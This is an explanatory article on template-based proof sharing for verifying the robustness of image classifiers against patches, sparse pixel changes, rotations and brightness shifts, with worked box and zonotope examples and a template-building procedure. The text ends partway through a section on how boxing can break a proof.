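# Template-based neural network verification: building and reusing proof templates across families of input perturbations

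## What a robustness verifier does and why one image can need hundreds of proofs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier switch to a wrong answer, and that an attacker can search for such changes. Testing may find some of them, but it cannot show that none exist, because even a small neighbourhood of an image contains far too many other images to try. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change of a given kind alters the classifier's answer on a given image.

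A verifier can handle some kinds of change with one proof per image, but it has to run hundreds for others, such as a small sticker that an attacker may place anywhere on the picture. These hundreds of proofs repeat much of the same work. Template-based verification, also known as proof sharing, avoids some of this repetition.

### Networks and local robustness

The classifiers are layered networks that take an image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A layer takes a list of numbers v, computes the affine expression Wv + b from its trained weights W and biases b, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Each number a layer produces is the output of one neuron. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network assigns the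 image to the class with the highest score.

Nearly all experiments on templates use small images from MNIST, which contains grey handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. The networks are small too. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) did much of their work on networks of seven fully connected layers with 200 neurons each, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Convolutional layers, which slide one small filter across the image, are also affine, so the same mathematics applies to them.

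Let N be a network with L layers, and let x be an image that N classifies as y. The input region I(x) is a set of images around x. N is locally robust on I(x) if it classifies every image in I(x) as y. This requires the score of y to exceed the score of every other class throughout the region, which gives nine inequalities for ten classes. The property is local, so a proof for one picture of a seven does not establish robustness around another. Local robustness also does not mean that y is the correct class for x.

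One region, one network and one property together make up a query, the unit in which verifiers work and in which the studies count.

### Pushing a box through the layers

A verifier cannot run the network on every image in a region, so it computes with sets. It encloses the input region in a simple geometric shape, then computes a shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this layer by layer up to the scores. This technique, called abstract interpretation, came from the analysis of ordinary programs. Gehr and colleagues brought it to convolutional networks in 2018 with an analyser called AI². *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes AI²'s design. The set computed at each layer is called the abstract shape. It has to contain every value the layer can take for the input region, and it may also contain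 values the layer can never take.

The simplest abstract shape is a box, which gives each neuron its own interval [l, u]. An affine layer computes weighted sums. To find the lowest value of a sum, the verifier uses the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. To find the highest value, it uses the opposite ends. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

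*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) works through a toy network with two inputs, x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4]. One hidden neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, which lies in [1.5, 2.5]. The other computes 5x₁ − 5x₂. Its lowest value is 5·0 − 5·0.4 = −2 and its highest is 5·0.1 − 5·0.3 = −1, so its interval is [−2, −1]. The ReLU then leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into the single value 0.

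Each of these intervals is exact, but the box they form is too large. Before the ReLU it contains the point (2.5, −1), which the network could reach only with x₁ = 0.15, a value outside the region. If a later step added the two numbers, the box rule would give [−0.5, 1.5], although the sum equals 10x₁ and so can only lie in [0, 1]. A box does not capture how two neurons depend on the same inputs, and the resulting overestimate grows from layer to layer.

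### Zonotopes and the price of an unstable neuron

A zonotope is the set of all points a + Ae, where a is a centre point, A is a matrix, and e is a list of noise symbols, each of which may take any value in [−1, 1]. The columns of A are called generators. The value of neuron i is aᵢ plus a sum of the noise symbols weighted by row i of A, so it ranges over aᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in that row. Neurons that share a noise symbol vary together, which is how the zonotope records the dependence between them.

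In the toy network, x₁ becomes 0.05 + 0.05e₁ and x₂ becomes 0.35 + 0.05e₂. The hidden neurons are then 2 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ and −1.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂. Their sum is 0.5 + 0.5e₁, which gives the correct range, [0, 1]. Zonotopes are exact for every affine layer, because the layer turns a + Ae into (Wa + b) + (WA)e, which is also a zonotope.

All the loss of precision therefore comes from the ReLU, and only at some neurons. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU lies in the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable and the zonotope rule is exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU keeps its value for some images in the abstract shape and sets it to 0 for others, and the verifier has to allow for both.

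The graph of the ReLU over such an interval has a kink at 0. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) traces the error to this shape: the kinked graph is not convex, whereas a zonotope always is, so any zonotope that covers the graph must also cover points off it. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives a good cover, a parallelogram sheared to fit the kink. For an input z in [l, u] its slope is s = u/(u − l), its lower edge is the line sz and its upper edge is the line s(z − l). In zonotope form the output is

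sz + m + m·e_new, with m = −sl/2,

where e_new is a fresh noise symbol that stands for the verifier's ignorance of where between the two edges the true value lies. On the textbook's example interval, [−1, 1], this parallelogram has area 1. A plain box around the same piece of graph has area 2, and the tightest convex cover, a triangle, has area ½, but a triangle is not a zonotope.

An example that goes back to AI² illustrates the rule. The inputs are 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. The zonotope gives it the value 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which ranges over [−2, 2], whereas boxes would give [−3, 3]. The zonotope's range has zero in its interior, so the neuron is unstable. The slope and m are both ½, so after the ReLU the neuron has the value 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.5e₂ − 0.25e₃ + 0.5e₄, with a range of [−1, 2]. A real ReLU never outputs a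 negative number, but the verifier has to carry these impossible values into the next layer, where wider intervals make more neurons' ranges cross zero, so those neurons become unstable too.

The vertical gap between the two edges measures the imprecision that one unstable neuron introduces. It equals u|l|/(u + |l|), which is tiny when the interval only just crosses zero and reaches a quarter of the interval's width when zero sits in the middle. Each unstable neuron also adds one generator, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, so the analysis takes longer because every later layer has to multiply a wider matrix. According to Das and colleagues, the imprecision compounds layer by layer and often leaves the final bounds too loose to be conclusive. Most of the problems that can arise with templates come from this imprecision.

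The template studies build on DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ handles two smoother activation functions besides the ReLU and works on convolutional and residual networks. It also accounts for floating-point rounding errors, which could otherwise make a proof that holds in exact arithmetic false for the network as a computer runs it.

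### What a proof guarantees, and what a failure means

The verifier proves the query if, at the last layer, the score of y is higher than every other score throughout the abstract shape. Ugare and colleagues give the standard definitions, in which a verifier is sound if the property holds for every image in the region whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it also proves every property that holds. Verifiers that push boxes or zonotopes forward are sound because each shape contains everything the layer can produce, but they are incomplete because the shape also contains points the layer can't produce. When an incomplete verifier fails, it returns "unknown", whether the network has a real weakness in the region or the shape was just too loose.

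Soundness depends on the rule for each layer being correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes an automated procedure that proves DeepZ's rules sound once someone has written them in a small specification language. The proof applies to the rules as written in that language, so it doesn't cover the code that the template studies run.

Complete verifiers usually do not scale to networks and workloads of this size, so it matters how many true properties an incomplete verifier misses. That number varies a great deal with the network. Das and colleagues ran DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and a box verifier on the same 750,000 queries per network. Each query lets a set of pixels vary in one of ten images. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against adversarial examples, DeepZ proved 58.1% of the queries and boxes proved 14.4%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable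 resistance to patches, boxes did slightly better, at 98.9% against 97.6%. This can happen because the zonotope's parallelogram includes negative outputs that the box rule excludes, so neither shape is always tighter.

Training a network without regard to robustness makes proofs harder to find, but studies differ on how much harder. Ugare and colleagues left such networks out of their tests because verification failed on them most of the time. Das and colleagues used different queries, and DeepZ proved 96.5% of them on an ordinarily trained MNIST network and 54.3% on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network.

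Verifiers can use more precise shapes, but they then run more slowly. On one MNIST network and the same scale of workload, Das and colleagues found that DeepPoly, a verifier that uses a form of polyhedra, was about eight times slower than DeepZ, and they decided not to use it in their evaluation.

### Four families of changes and how many queries they need

A perturbation family is the set of all changes of one kind that an attacker may make. The classic example is faint noise, where the attacker may change every pixel by at most some small ε. The region of possible images is then a single box, with one interval per pixel, and the verifier needs only one query for it. The template studies split each of the four families below into many queries, usually because a single box around the whole region would be far too loose.

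**Patches.** The attacker picks a square of p × p pixels anywhere in the image and sets those pixels to any values at all. For a square with its top-left corner at row i and column j, the input region is the set of all images with values in [0, 1] that agree with x outside the square. That is a box: the pixels in the square have the interval [0, 1] and all the others have a single value. In an image h pixels high and w pixels wide the corner has (h − p + 1)(w − p + 1) possible positions. A 2 × 2 patch therefore gives 27 × 27 = 729 queries on MNIST and 31 × 31 = 961 on CIFAR-10. (Das and colleagues give 1,024 for CIFAR-10, which is the number of pixels and not the number of places where the patch fits.)

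Each of the 729 positions needs its own proof, because the attack succeeds if it works at any one of them. A single box enclosing all 729 boxes cannot replace these proofs. Every pixel belongs to some patch, so even the smallest such box gives every pixel the interval [0, 1]. It therefore contains every possible image, including pictures of all the other digits, and the property is false there.

In a **sparse pixel change**, the attacker may change up to c pixels anywhere in the image. The region is the set of images z with ‖z − x‖₀ ≤ c, where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, so these changes are called L₀ perturbations. For a fixed set S of c pixels, the region is again a box, in which each pixel in S can take any value in [0, 1] and every other pixel keeps its value in x. Checking sets of exactly c pixels is enough, because their boxes also contain the images in which fewer pixels change.

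An MNIST image has 784 pixels and so 80,007,984 sets of three pixels. (Ugare and colleagues write 729 instead of 784 in this calculation, but their point stands.) A CIFAR-10 image has about 178 million. Ugare and colleagues measured plain DeepZ at roughly 41 seconds per 1,000 sets on a seven-layer MNIST network. At that speed, verifying every set in a single image would take about 38 days.

Their tests get round this either by drawing 1,000 triples at random or by verifying all 1,140 triples in a 5 × 4 block of pixels at the centre of the image, where most of the digit or object lies. Proofs for all the central triples are a full guarantee against an attacker limited to triples in that block. Proofs for 1,000 random triples guarantee only those triples, about one in 80,000. If all 1,000 proofs succeed, it is likely that fewer than 0.3% of all triples would fail, but 0.3% is still about 240,000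 triples, and an attacker needs only one. The random sample is therefore a good workload for timing a verifier but not a robustness certificate for the image. Covering designs do give the full guarantee, by verifying larger pixel sets that together contain every triple, but they need tens of thousands of queries per image.

**Rotations.** The attacker turns the image by an angle γ from some range Γ, and the region is the set of all the rotated images. Only γ varies, but the region is hard to describe exactly. A rotated pixel rarely lands on the pixel grid, so the rotation blends neighbouring pixels, and as γ varies the image traces a curve with no simple formula through the space of all images. Verifiers enclose this curve in a box that holds, for each pixel, all the values it takes over the range of angles. Over a wide range the box is very loose, because it also includes images whose pixels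 take their values from different angles. The range is therefore split into short intervals, and each one is verified separately. Ugare and colleagues use angles from −5 to 5 degrees, on MNIST only, because they knew of no way to get CIFAR-10 networks that resist rotation.

**Brightness and contrast shifts.** These papers use "brightness" for two quite different attacks. In the study by Das and colleagues, it is a uniform shift of up to ±1%, combined with a contrast change of up to ±10% and a rotation of up to ±2 degrees. If the verifier divides each of these three ranges into r intervals, it has to check every combination, which takes r³ queries (64, 216, 512 and 1,000 for r = 4, 6, 8 and 10). With r = 10, each query covers 0.4 degrees of rotation.

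The brightness attack in Ugare and colleagues, which comes from earlier work on testing networks, lets each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ rise independently to any value up to 1, while darker pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.93 can take any value from 0.93 to 1, but one at 0.85 cannot change. This region is already a box, though Ugare and colleagues still split it for precision. Unlike the uniform shift, which has one degree of freedom and changes a digit's black background, this attack leaves the background alone and has one degree of freedom per bright pixel. A proof or speed-up for one attack is therefore not evidence about the other.

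For patches and sparse pixel changes, the attack determines the number of proofs. For rotation, contrast and uniform brightness, the person running the verifier chooses r, and a larger r gives tighter boxes but requires more proofs. Together, the r³ pieces cover the whole range, so proving every piece proves the family.

Each proof is quick, but one image can need hundreds of them. Ugare and colleagues ran DeepZ on a 24-core machine, where it took about 32 seconds per image for the 729 patches on the seven-layer MNIST network and about 148 seconds for the 961 patches on an eight-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network. At those rates, running all 10,000 test images in each dataset would take nearly four days for MNIST and about seventeen days for CIFAR-10, with one patch size and one network each.

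### The template idea and its short history

All 729 patch queries use the same image, network and property, and differ only in which four pixels are free to change. After a few layers, their abstract shapes are often similar. The verifier can therefore pick a hidden layer k, called the template layer, choose a large region there, and prove once that the remaining layers classify every point in the region correctly. This makes the region a valid template. Each later query goes through the first k layers as usual. If its abstract shape then lies inside the template, which is called a match, the query is proved and the verifier stops. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the last layer. Whether this saves time depends on how many queries match, how early the template layer comes, and how long the template took to create.

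Christian Sprecher, Marc Fischer and three colleagues posted the idea in September 2021 as *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification*. A later version, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, with Fischer as first author, appeared in 2022 at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification. In April 2022, Ugare and colleagues published FANC, a tool that carries templates from one network over to compressed copies of it. The next direct step came four years later, at the Static Analysis Symposium of 2026, where Das and colleagues presented a study of when templates fail to save time. They also presented FastCert, a tool that tries a small sample of queries before deciding whether to use templates and at which layers. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of DeepZ, is an author of all these papers, so the published measurements come from a fairly small circle of researchers.

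## How one proof can contain another

The simplest template is the abstract shape of a query that the verifier has already proved. Write hₖ(I) for the shape after the first k layers when the verifier starts from input region I. A query with region I₂ matches an already proved query with region I₁ at layer k if

hₖ(I₂) ⊆ hₖ(I₁).

The first proof then covers the second query too. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) calls this relation proof subsumption.

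A match is expected when the input region I₂ lies inside I₁. Matches are useful when neither input region contains the other. For example, a 2 × 2 patch can turn a black pixel white, which faint noise with ε = 0.1 can't do, but the noise can alter the 780 pixels outside the patch. The two regions share only the images in which no pixels change except the four in the patch, each by at most 0.1. After a layer or two, however, the patch's shape often lies inside the noise's shape, and then a proof about the noise is also a proof about the patch.

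When the shapes are boxes, the verifier checks for a match one neuron at a time. The new interval has to lie inside the old one for every neuron in the layer, so a single neuron can prevent a match.

### Valid templates and the safe region

The stored region can be any region at layer k on which the rest of the network is known to be safe, even if it doesn't have the shape of an earlier query. The largest safe region is the set of all values at layer k that the remaining layers classify as y. This set is a preimage, the set of inputs that a function sends into a chosen set of outputs. Here the function is the part of the network after layer k, and the chosen outputs are those in which y has the highest score.

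*PREMAP* (2024) defines a network's preimage for inputs restricted to a box and output sets bounded by flat faces. It computes regions that provably lie inside the preimage or provably enclose it. Approximation is necessary because computing the exact preimage is intractable, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) notes.

A valid template lies entirely within the safe region, because a sound verifier has proved that the property holds for every point in it. However, the verifier may be too imprecise to prove the property for other regions that are also safe. Templates are therefore limited by both the true boundary between the classes and the verifier's imprecision in the layers after k. Larger templates cover more queries, but finding the largest one takes a lot of computation even for boxes, as Ugare and colleagues note, and practical methods look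 for a good one instead.

### A worked example

The toy network of Ugare and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Its hidden neurons are x₃ = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and x₄ = 5x₁ − 5x₂ before the ReLU, and x₅ and x₆ are their values after it. Let the two class scores be o₁ = 2x₅ + 1 and o₂ = x₆, with output weights chosen for illustration. The property to prove is that the first class has the higher score, o₁ > o₂.

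As a template, take the box x₃ ∈ [0.5, 3.5], x₄ ∈ [−2, 1], placed just before the ReLU. To check that it is valid, push it through the rest of the network:

- The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second, so x₅ ∈ [0.5, 3.5] and x₆ ∈ [0, 1].
- The scores then satisfy o₁ ∈ [2·0.5 + 1, 2·3.5 + 1] = [2, 8] and o₂ ∈ [0, 1].

The lowest possible o₁ is 2 and the highest possible o₂ is 1, so the network predicts the first class everywhere in the box and the template is valid. Ugare and colleagues use three input regions, which the first layer maps as follows.

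| Query | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | [0, 0.1] | [0.3, 0.4] | [1.5, 2.5] | [−2, −1] |
| Second | [0.05, 0.15] | [0.15, 0.25] | [1, 2] | [−1, 0] |
| Third | [0.2, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.3] | [2.25, 2.75] | [−0.5, 0] |
| Template | | | [0.5, 3.5] | [−2, 1] |

All three queries match the template because it contains their hidden boxes. The first box only just fits, since its lower bound for x₄ equals the template's. The three input regions have no point in common, and none of the hidden boxes contains another, so a verifier that had saved only one query's box could not have reused it for the other two.

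The safe region is also easy to write down in this example. The first class wins exactly when x₄ < 1 + 2·max(x₃, 0), which is the region below a bent line in the plane. The template's nearest corner to that line is (0.5, 1), where the limit on x₄ is 2, so the template would still be valid if its upper bound on x₄ were raised to 1.9. In a real network, with hundreds of neurons and several remaining layers, nobody can write the boundary down, and the verifier can only test one candidate box after another.

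### How often a patch lies inside noise

Fischer and colleagues measured how often one proof contains another on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, which was trained for robustness and had 94% accuracy. For each noise level, they picked 1,000 random images on which the verifier could prove robustness to the noise, and placed two random 2 × 2 patches on each. Using boxes for all the shapes, they then counted how many of the 2,000 patch shapes lay inside the noise shape of the same image.

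| Noise level | Test images proved robust to the noise | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 89.74% | 61.40% | 72.85% | 77.65% | 81.75% | 82.70% |
| ε = 0.2 | 81.40% | 62.85% | 77.05% | 82.40% | 86.05% | 86.60% |

With 2,000 patches, each match rate has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, so the small gap between the two rows at layer 1 could be due to chance. That error is too small to explain the rest of the pattern. Most patches match after a single layer, more than half of the later gain comes at layer 2, and by layer 5 only about one patch in six or seven still doesn't match. These figures apply only to images whose noise proof succeeded. At ε = 0.2 the noise proof fails for nearly a fifth of the test images, so a verifier would need a smaller ε to make a template for them.

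### The three hypotheses of 2021

In the 2021 version of the work, Fischer and colleagues based the method on three hypotheses about robustness proofs, not limited to a single image. The first was that look-alike images produce overlapping shapes at the hidden layers. They tested it on pairs of MNIST images, using the five-layer network and a convolutional one. On the convolutional network with ε = 0.1, 43% of look-alike pairs overlapped to the required degree at the sixth layer, against 1% of random pairs from the same class and 1% of entirely random pairs. With ε = 0.2 and a stricter threshold, the figures were 69%, 14% and 2%.

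The second hypothesis is that a verifier can prove one region that covers the shapes of several similar images. This held for 94% of the groups of similar images tested. In the illustrated example, the region was the smallest box around the shapes of six images, and an exact verifier proved it. A looser verifier such as DeepZ may fail on a region like that. The shapes also don't have to be close together, since one box can cover shapes that lie far apart as long as no other class comes in between. The result is therefore evidence that the safe region has room for large templates, but it does little to explain why shapes nest.

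The table above relates to the third hypothesis, that the proof for one kind of change can contain the proof for another. For randomly placed patches, containment reached 77% in the 2021 experiments and 86.6% in the measurements published in 2022.

### Why shapes come to lie inside one another

Fischer and colleagues conjecture two causes. One is that abstract shapes become less precise from layer to layer, and the resulting larger shapes are more likely to contain others. The other, which they consider more fundamental, is that a network gradually discards pixel detail and keeps what matters for the class, so the activations of similar images become closer together. The same might then be true of sets of images.

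The toy network can produce a match in either way. The sum x₃ + x₄, which equals 10x₁, illustrates the first cause. For the first query, the sum lies in [0, 1], but box arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5]. For a new query with x₁ ∈ [0.12, 0.14] and x₂ fixed at 0.2, it lies in [1.2, 1.4]. If the next layer computed this sum, the new query would match the first one there only because box arithmetic is imprecise, since the true ranges don't overlap.

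A query with x₁ ∈ [0.15, 0.2] and x₂ ∈ [0.2, 0.25] illustrates the second cause. It gives x₃ ∈ [1.75, 2.25] and x₄ ∈ [−0.5, 0]. Before the ReLU, it does not match the first query, whose x₄ lies in [−2, −1]. After the ReLU, it matches, because x₆ is 0 for both queries and its x₅ ∈ [1.75, 2.25] lies inside the first query's [1.5, 2.5]. Every interval here is exact, and the match occurs because the ReLU removes the difference in x₄.

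A third mechanism is mixing, in which a layer combines several neurons and so evens out a change that was large in one of them. This needs neither imprecision nor anything the network has learned. Suppose boxes A and B have the same centre, and A reaches 3 units either way in both of its neurons, while B reaches 4 units in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Neither contains the other. If both neurons in the next layer compute the average of these two, A reaches 3 units in each and B reaches 2, so B now lies inside A. Fischer and colleagues describe a related condition when they discuss which networks suit templates: the noise has to spread through the layers until it reaches every neuron that the patch reaches. Fully connected layers allow this at once, whereas a convolution only passes values on to nearby positions.

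Spreading largely explains the matches at layer 1. A neuron there computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Noise of size ε can move the sum by ε times the total of all the absolute weights, while a patch can move it by at most the total of the four absolute weights under the patch. If all the weights were of equal size, noise with ε = 0.1 would move the neuron about twenty times as far as the patch. The patch's box can extend beyond the noise box only if some neuron puts an unusually large share of its weight on those four pixels. Imprecision can't have built up yet, because each neuron's interval is still exact after one layer, although the true sets need not be nested even where the boxes are. At ε = 0.1, layer 1 has about three quarters as many matches as layer 5, so growing imprecision can account for at most the remaining quarter.

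Fischer and colleagues infer their two causes from the rise in match rate with depth and with ε. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate could not have fallen in either case, whatever the cause, and only the size of each rise is informative. Ugare and colleagues point out that box analysis is monotonic, meaning that if one region lies inside another, its boxes lie inside the other's boxes at every later layer. A patch that matches at layer 1 therefore still matches at layer 5, so the rates in each row of the table cannot fall. Similarly, for any given image, noise of 0.2 contains noise of 0.1 and must match at least as many patches.

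Das and colleagues also found that later layers match more often. Nothing guaranteed this result, because they used DeepZ, which is not monotonic, and enlarged the template at each layer separately. They too attribute the increase to the network distilling semantic features, but the verifier may simply be able to prove larger templates at later layers, because fewer layers remain in which it can lose precision.

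### Evidence on imprecision

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure of the first cause called propagation tightness, which is the exact width of an output's range divided by the width that layer-by-layer boxes give. A value of 1 means that the boxes give the exact width. In the toy sum above, the exact width is 1 and the box width is 2, so the tightness is 0.5. The extra width arises because boxes add up absolute weights at each layer, whereas positive and negative contributions can cancel in the exact calculation.

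On a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network, they measured tightness for very small input boxes. Tightness was 0.80 and 0.98 for networks trained with box bounds, depending on the noise level used in training. It was 0.001 and 0.007 for networks trained only against adversarial examples, which means that boxes overestimated their ranges by a factor of a hundred or more. With DeepZ and one template at each of layers 2 and 3, Das and colleagues matched 87.0% of queries on a large MNIST network trained for provable resistance to patches, but 0.5% on an MNIST network trained against adversarial examples. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if imprecision were the main source of matches, because networks trained only against adversarial examples should then match far more often.

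Their comparison of verifiers on the same networks supports a similar conclusion, though less clearly. On all six MNIST networks, the more precise zonotopes gave more matches than boxes did. On the ordinarily trained network, the match rates were 56.0% for zonotopes and 0.0% for boxes. On CIFAR-10, zonotopes did better on two networks, boxes did better on two others, and neither gave any matches on the remaining two.

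Neither comparison rules out imprecision as a cause, because imprecision has two opposing effects. It widens the shape of a given noise region, which helps, but it also makes that shape harder to prove, so the verifier must start from a smaller noise region. The results of Das and colleagues combine both effects, so they are good evidence that imprecision does more harm than good in practice, but they do not show how many successful matches depend on it.

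### Evidence that activations draw together

The pairs of images from 2021 are the best direct evidence for the second cause. All the boxes came from the same network with the same ε, yet at the sixth layer the look-alike pairs overlapped far more often than the random ones. Imprecision alone would not produce such a difference unless the boxes of look-alike images were much larger. At the first layer, with ε = 0.1, the boxes were so large that 94% of the entirely random pairs overlapped, as did 100% of the look-alike pairs. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the first convolution, which adds up the uncertainty of every pixel under its filter. By the fourth layer only 1% of the look-alike pairs overlapped, and the rate then rose again. However, overlap is a weaker condition than containment, and these were pairs of different images, whereas all the patch queries for one image share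 that image.

Theory supports the general idea that activations within a class draw together. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) finds that in deep linear networks, which have no ReLU, the features of images in the same class compress geometrically from shallow to deep layers, by a roughly constant factor per layer. It also cites experiments in which trained nonlinear networks separated the classes at a geometric rate. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a geometric law for the same kind of compression. In wide networks, the total compression depends on the ratio of depth to width.

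These results are only weak support for templates, because they describe typical images, while an abstract shape has to cover the most extreme image in its region. Adversarial examples show that a tiny change to an image can greatly alter the activations. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 but said that they study networks trained to be robust, in which the activations of similar images stay closer together. That would fit the low match rates Das and colleagues found on many networks without such training. But even in a robust network, it is not enough for the activations to draw closer together. The patch shape has to shrink relative to the noise shape, because if both shrink by half, neither comes any closer to containing the other.

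### What would separate the causes

One experiment on the five-layer network would mostly settle how many matches are due to imprecision. With the noise held at a fixed ε, whether or not the verifier can prove it, one could use an exact solver to compute the true range of every hidden neuron, for the noise and for each patch, and count the matches between these ranges. Any match that appears with boxes but not with exact ranges was due to imprecision. This should be feasible for a small network, since Mao and colleagues used such a solver to compute exact tightness for a small convolutional network on MNIST.

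The matches that survive could still come from spreading. A network with random weights would help isolate that effect, because it has learned nothing about digits and its boxes are very loose. For a linear network with random weights and 100 neurons per layer, the formulas of Mao and colleagues give a tightness of about 0.125 over two layers and at most 0.016 over five. If the exact ranges nested as often in a random network as in a trained one, learned features could not be the reason for the nesting.

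Finally, one could sample images from the noise region and the patch regions and measure how far their activations are from the original image's at each layer. If the second cause applies, the patched images should move closer to the original, relative to the noisy ones, as depth increases, and more so in trained networks than in random ones.

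## Building templates for patches, pixel changes, rotations and brightness shifts

A patch's abstract shape often lies inside the shape of faint noise, so a verifier can make its templates from noise. It then has to choose how much noise to use and which pixels to apply it to. With too little noise, few queries match the template, and with too much, the verifier can't prove the template valid. It also has to choose quickly, because it builds new templates for every image before running that image's queries.

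### The ideal problem

Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification*, begin with what a perfect method would do. Given a network, a template layer k and a limit of m templates, it would choose T₁, …, Tₘ at layer k so as to

maximise the share of queries I with hₖ(I) ⊆ Tᵢ for at least one i, where every Tᵢ is valid.

The limit m reduces the computation needed to make templates and compare queries with them. The verifier that proves the templates valid may differ from the one that handles the queries.

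An exact search is infeasible. Even with m = 1 and candidates limited to the smallest boxes around groups of query shapes, the 729 patches on an MNIST image form 2⁷²⁹ groups, or about 10²¹⁹, and each box would need its own proof.

One could instead look for the largest valid template and hope that it contains many queries. Ugare and colleagues define a maximal valid template as one that no larger valid template contains. Computing one is slow even for boxes. Zonotopes add another obstacle, since a set may have no smallest zonotope around it. For example, a disc has none because adding generators always allows a tighter fit.

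A template can also be maximal without being the best one. In the toy network, the first class wins when x₄ < 1 + 2·max(x₃, 0). So for any a > 0, the region with x₃ ≥ a and x₄ < 1 + 2a is a maximal valid template among boxes. Increasing a allows more values of x₄ but fewer values of x₃, so the best choice of a depends on where the queries lie.

### Surrogate regions

The practical method gives up the free choice of template. Sprecher and colleagues consider only templates that the verifier computes from some input region, called the surrogate region. This region doesn't have to belong to the perturbation family. They use noise on a chosen set of pixels π, called a mask:

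For an image x, a set of pixels π and a bound ε, the set of perturbed images is S(π, ε) = { z : |zₚ − xₚ| ≤ ε for each pixel p in π, and zₚ = xₚ for all other pixels }.

They also fix the masks in advance, which leaves only one number, ε, to find for each template. With a box verifier, more noise can only enlarge the template, so the best ε is the largest one that still gives a valid template. This replaces the infeasible search over groups of queries with m searches, each over a single number.

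The possible gain from better templates depends on the network. On a seven-layer MNIST network, Sprecher and colleagues matched 94.1% of patches with one whole-image noise region, so perfect templates could have added at most 5.9 percentage points. On a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, they matched 34.2% of patches, although DeepZ could prove 60.9%, so better templates might have helped a good deal.

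### From noise to template, step by step

The procedure, which the 2022 version of the work sets out as its Algorithm 2, runs as follows for one image.

1. Choose a mask π.
2. Find the largest ε for which the verifier proves the property on S(π, ε) through all L layers. This is a binary search: try the middle of the current range of ε, keep the upper half after a success and the lower half after a failure, and repeat.
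3. Take the zonotope that the successful proof computed at layer k.
4. Replace the zonotope with its bounding box, which keeps each neuron's interval and drops the dependencies between neurons.
5. Push this box through the remaining layers. If the proof fails, shrink the box about its centre by a factor β and use a second binary search to find the largest β for which the proof succeeds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each further template layer, with the same ε. Then go on to the next mask.

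Step 4 is included because checking whether a query lies inside a box takes little computation, whereas checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is computationally hard. Each trial in the search for β takes less computation than one in the search for ε because it starts at layer k. In a seven-layer network with templates at layer 2, for example, a trial passes through only five layers.

The method for building templates has changed little since 2021. Das and colleagues also start with a binary search for the largest noise region they can verify. They describe the second stage as relaxing the shape at layer k, which means enlarging it as long as they can still verify the rest of the network. Whether a box must shrink or can grow depends on how much of the proof's safety margin the boxing has used up.

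### Why boxing can break a proof

A bounding box contains points that the zonotope excludes, and the property may fail at those points. In the toy network, for example, the first layer maps the image x = (0.2, 0.2) to x₃ = 2 and x₄ = 0. As before, the scores are o₁ = 2x₅ + 1 and o₂ = x₆.

With noise of ε = 0.19 on both pixels, the hidden neurons are

x₃ = 2 + 0.95e₁ + 0.95e₂ and x₄ = 0.95e₁ − 0.95e₂.

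The first ranges over [0.1, 3.9] and is stable. The second ranges over [−1.9, 1.9] and is unstable, so DeepZ's ReLU rule turns it into x₆ = 0.475 + 0.475e₁ − 0.475e₂ + 0.475e₃. The difference between the scores is then

o₁ − o₂ = 4.525 + 1.425e₁ + 2.375e₂ − 0.475e₃,

which is at least 4.525 − 4.275 = 0.25. The first class wins throughout the region, and the noise proof succeeds. (The same calculation for general ε gives a lower bound of 5 − 25ε, so the search in step 2 would settle just below 0.2.)

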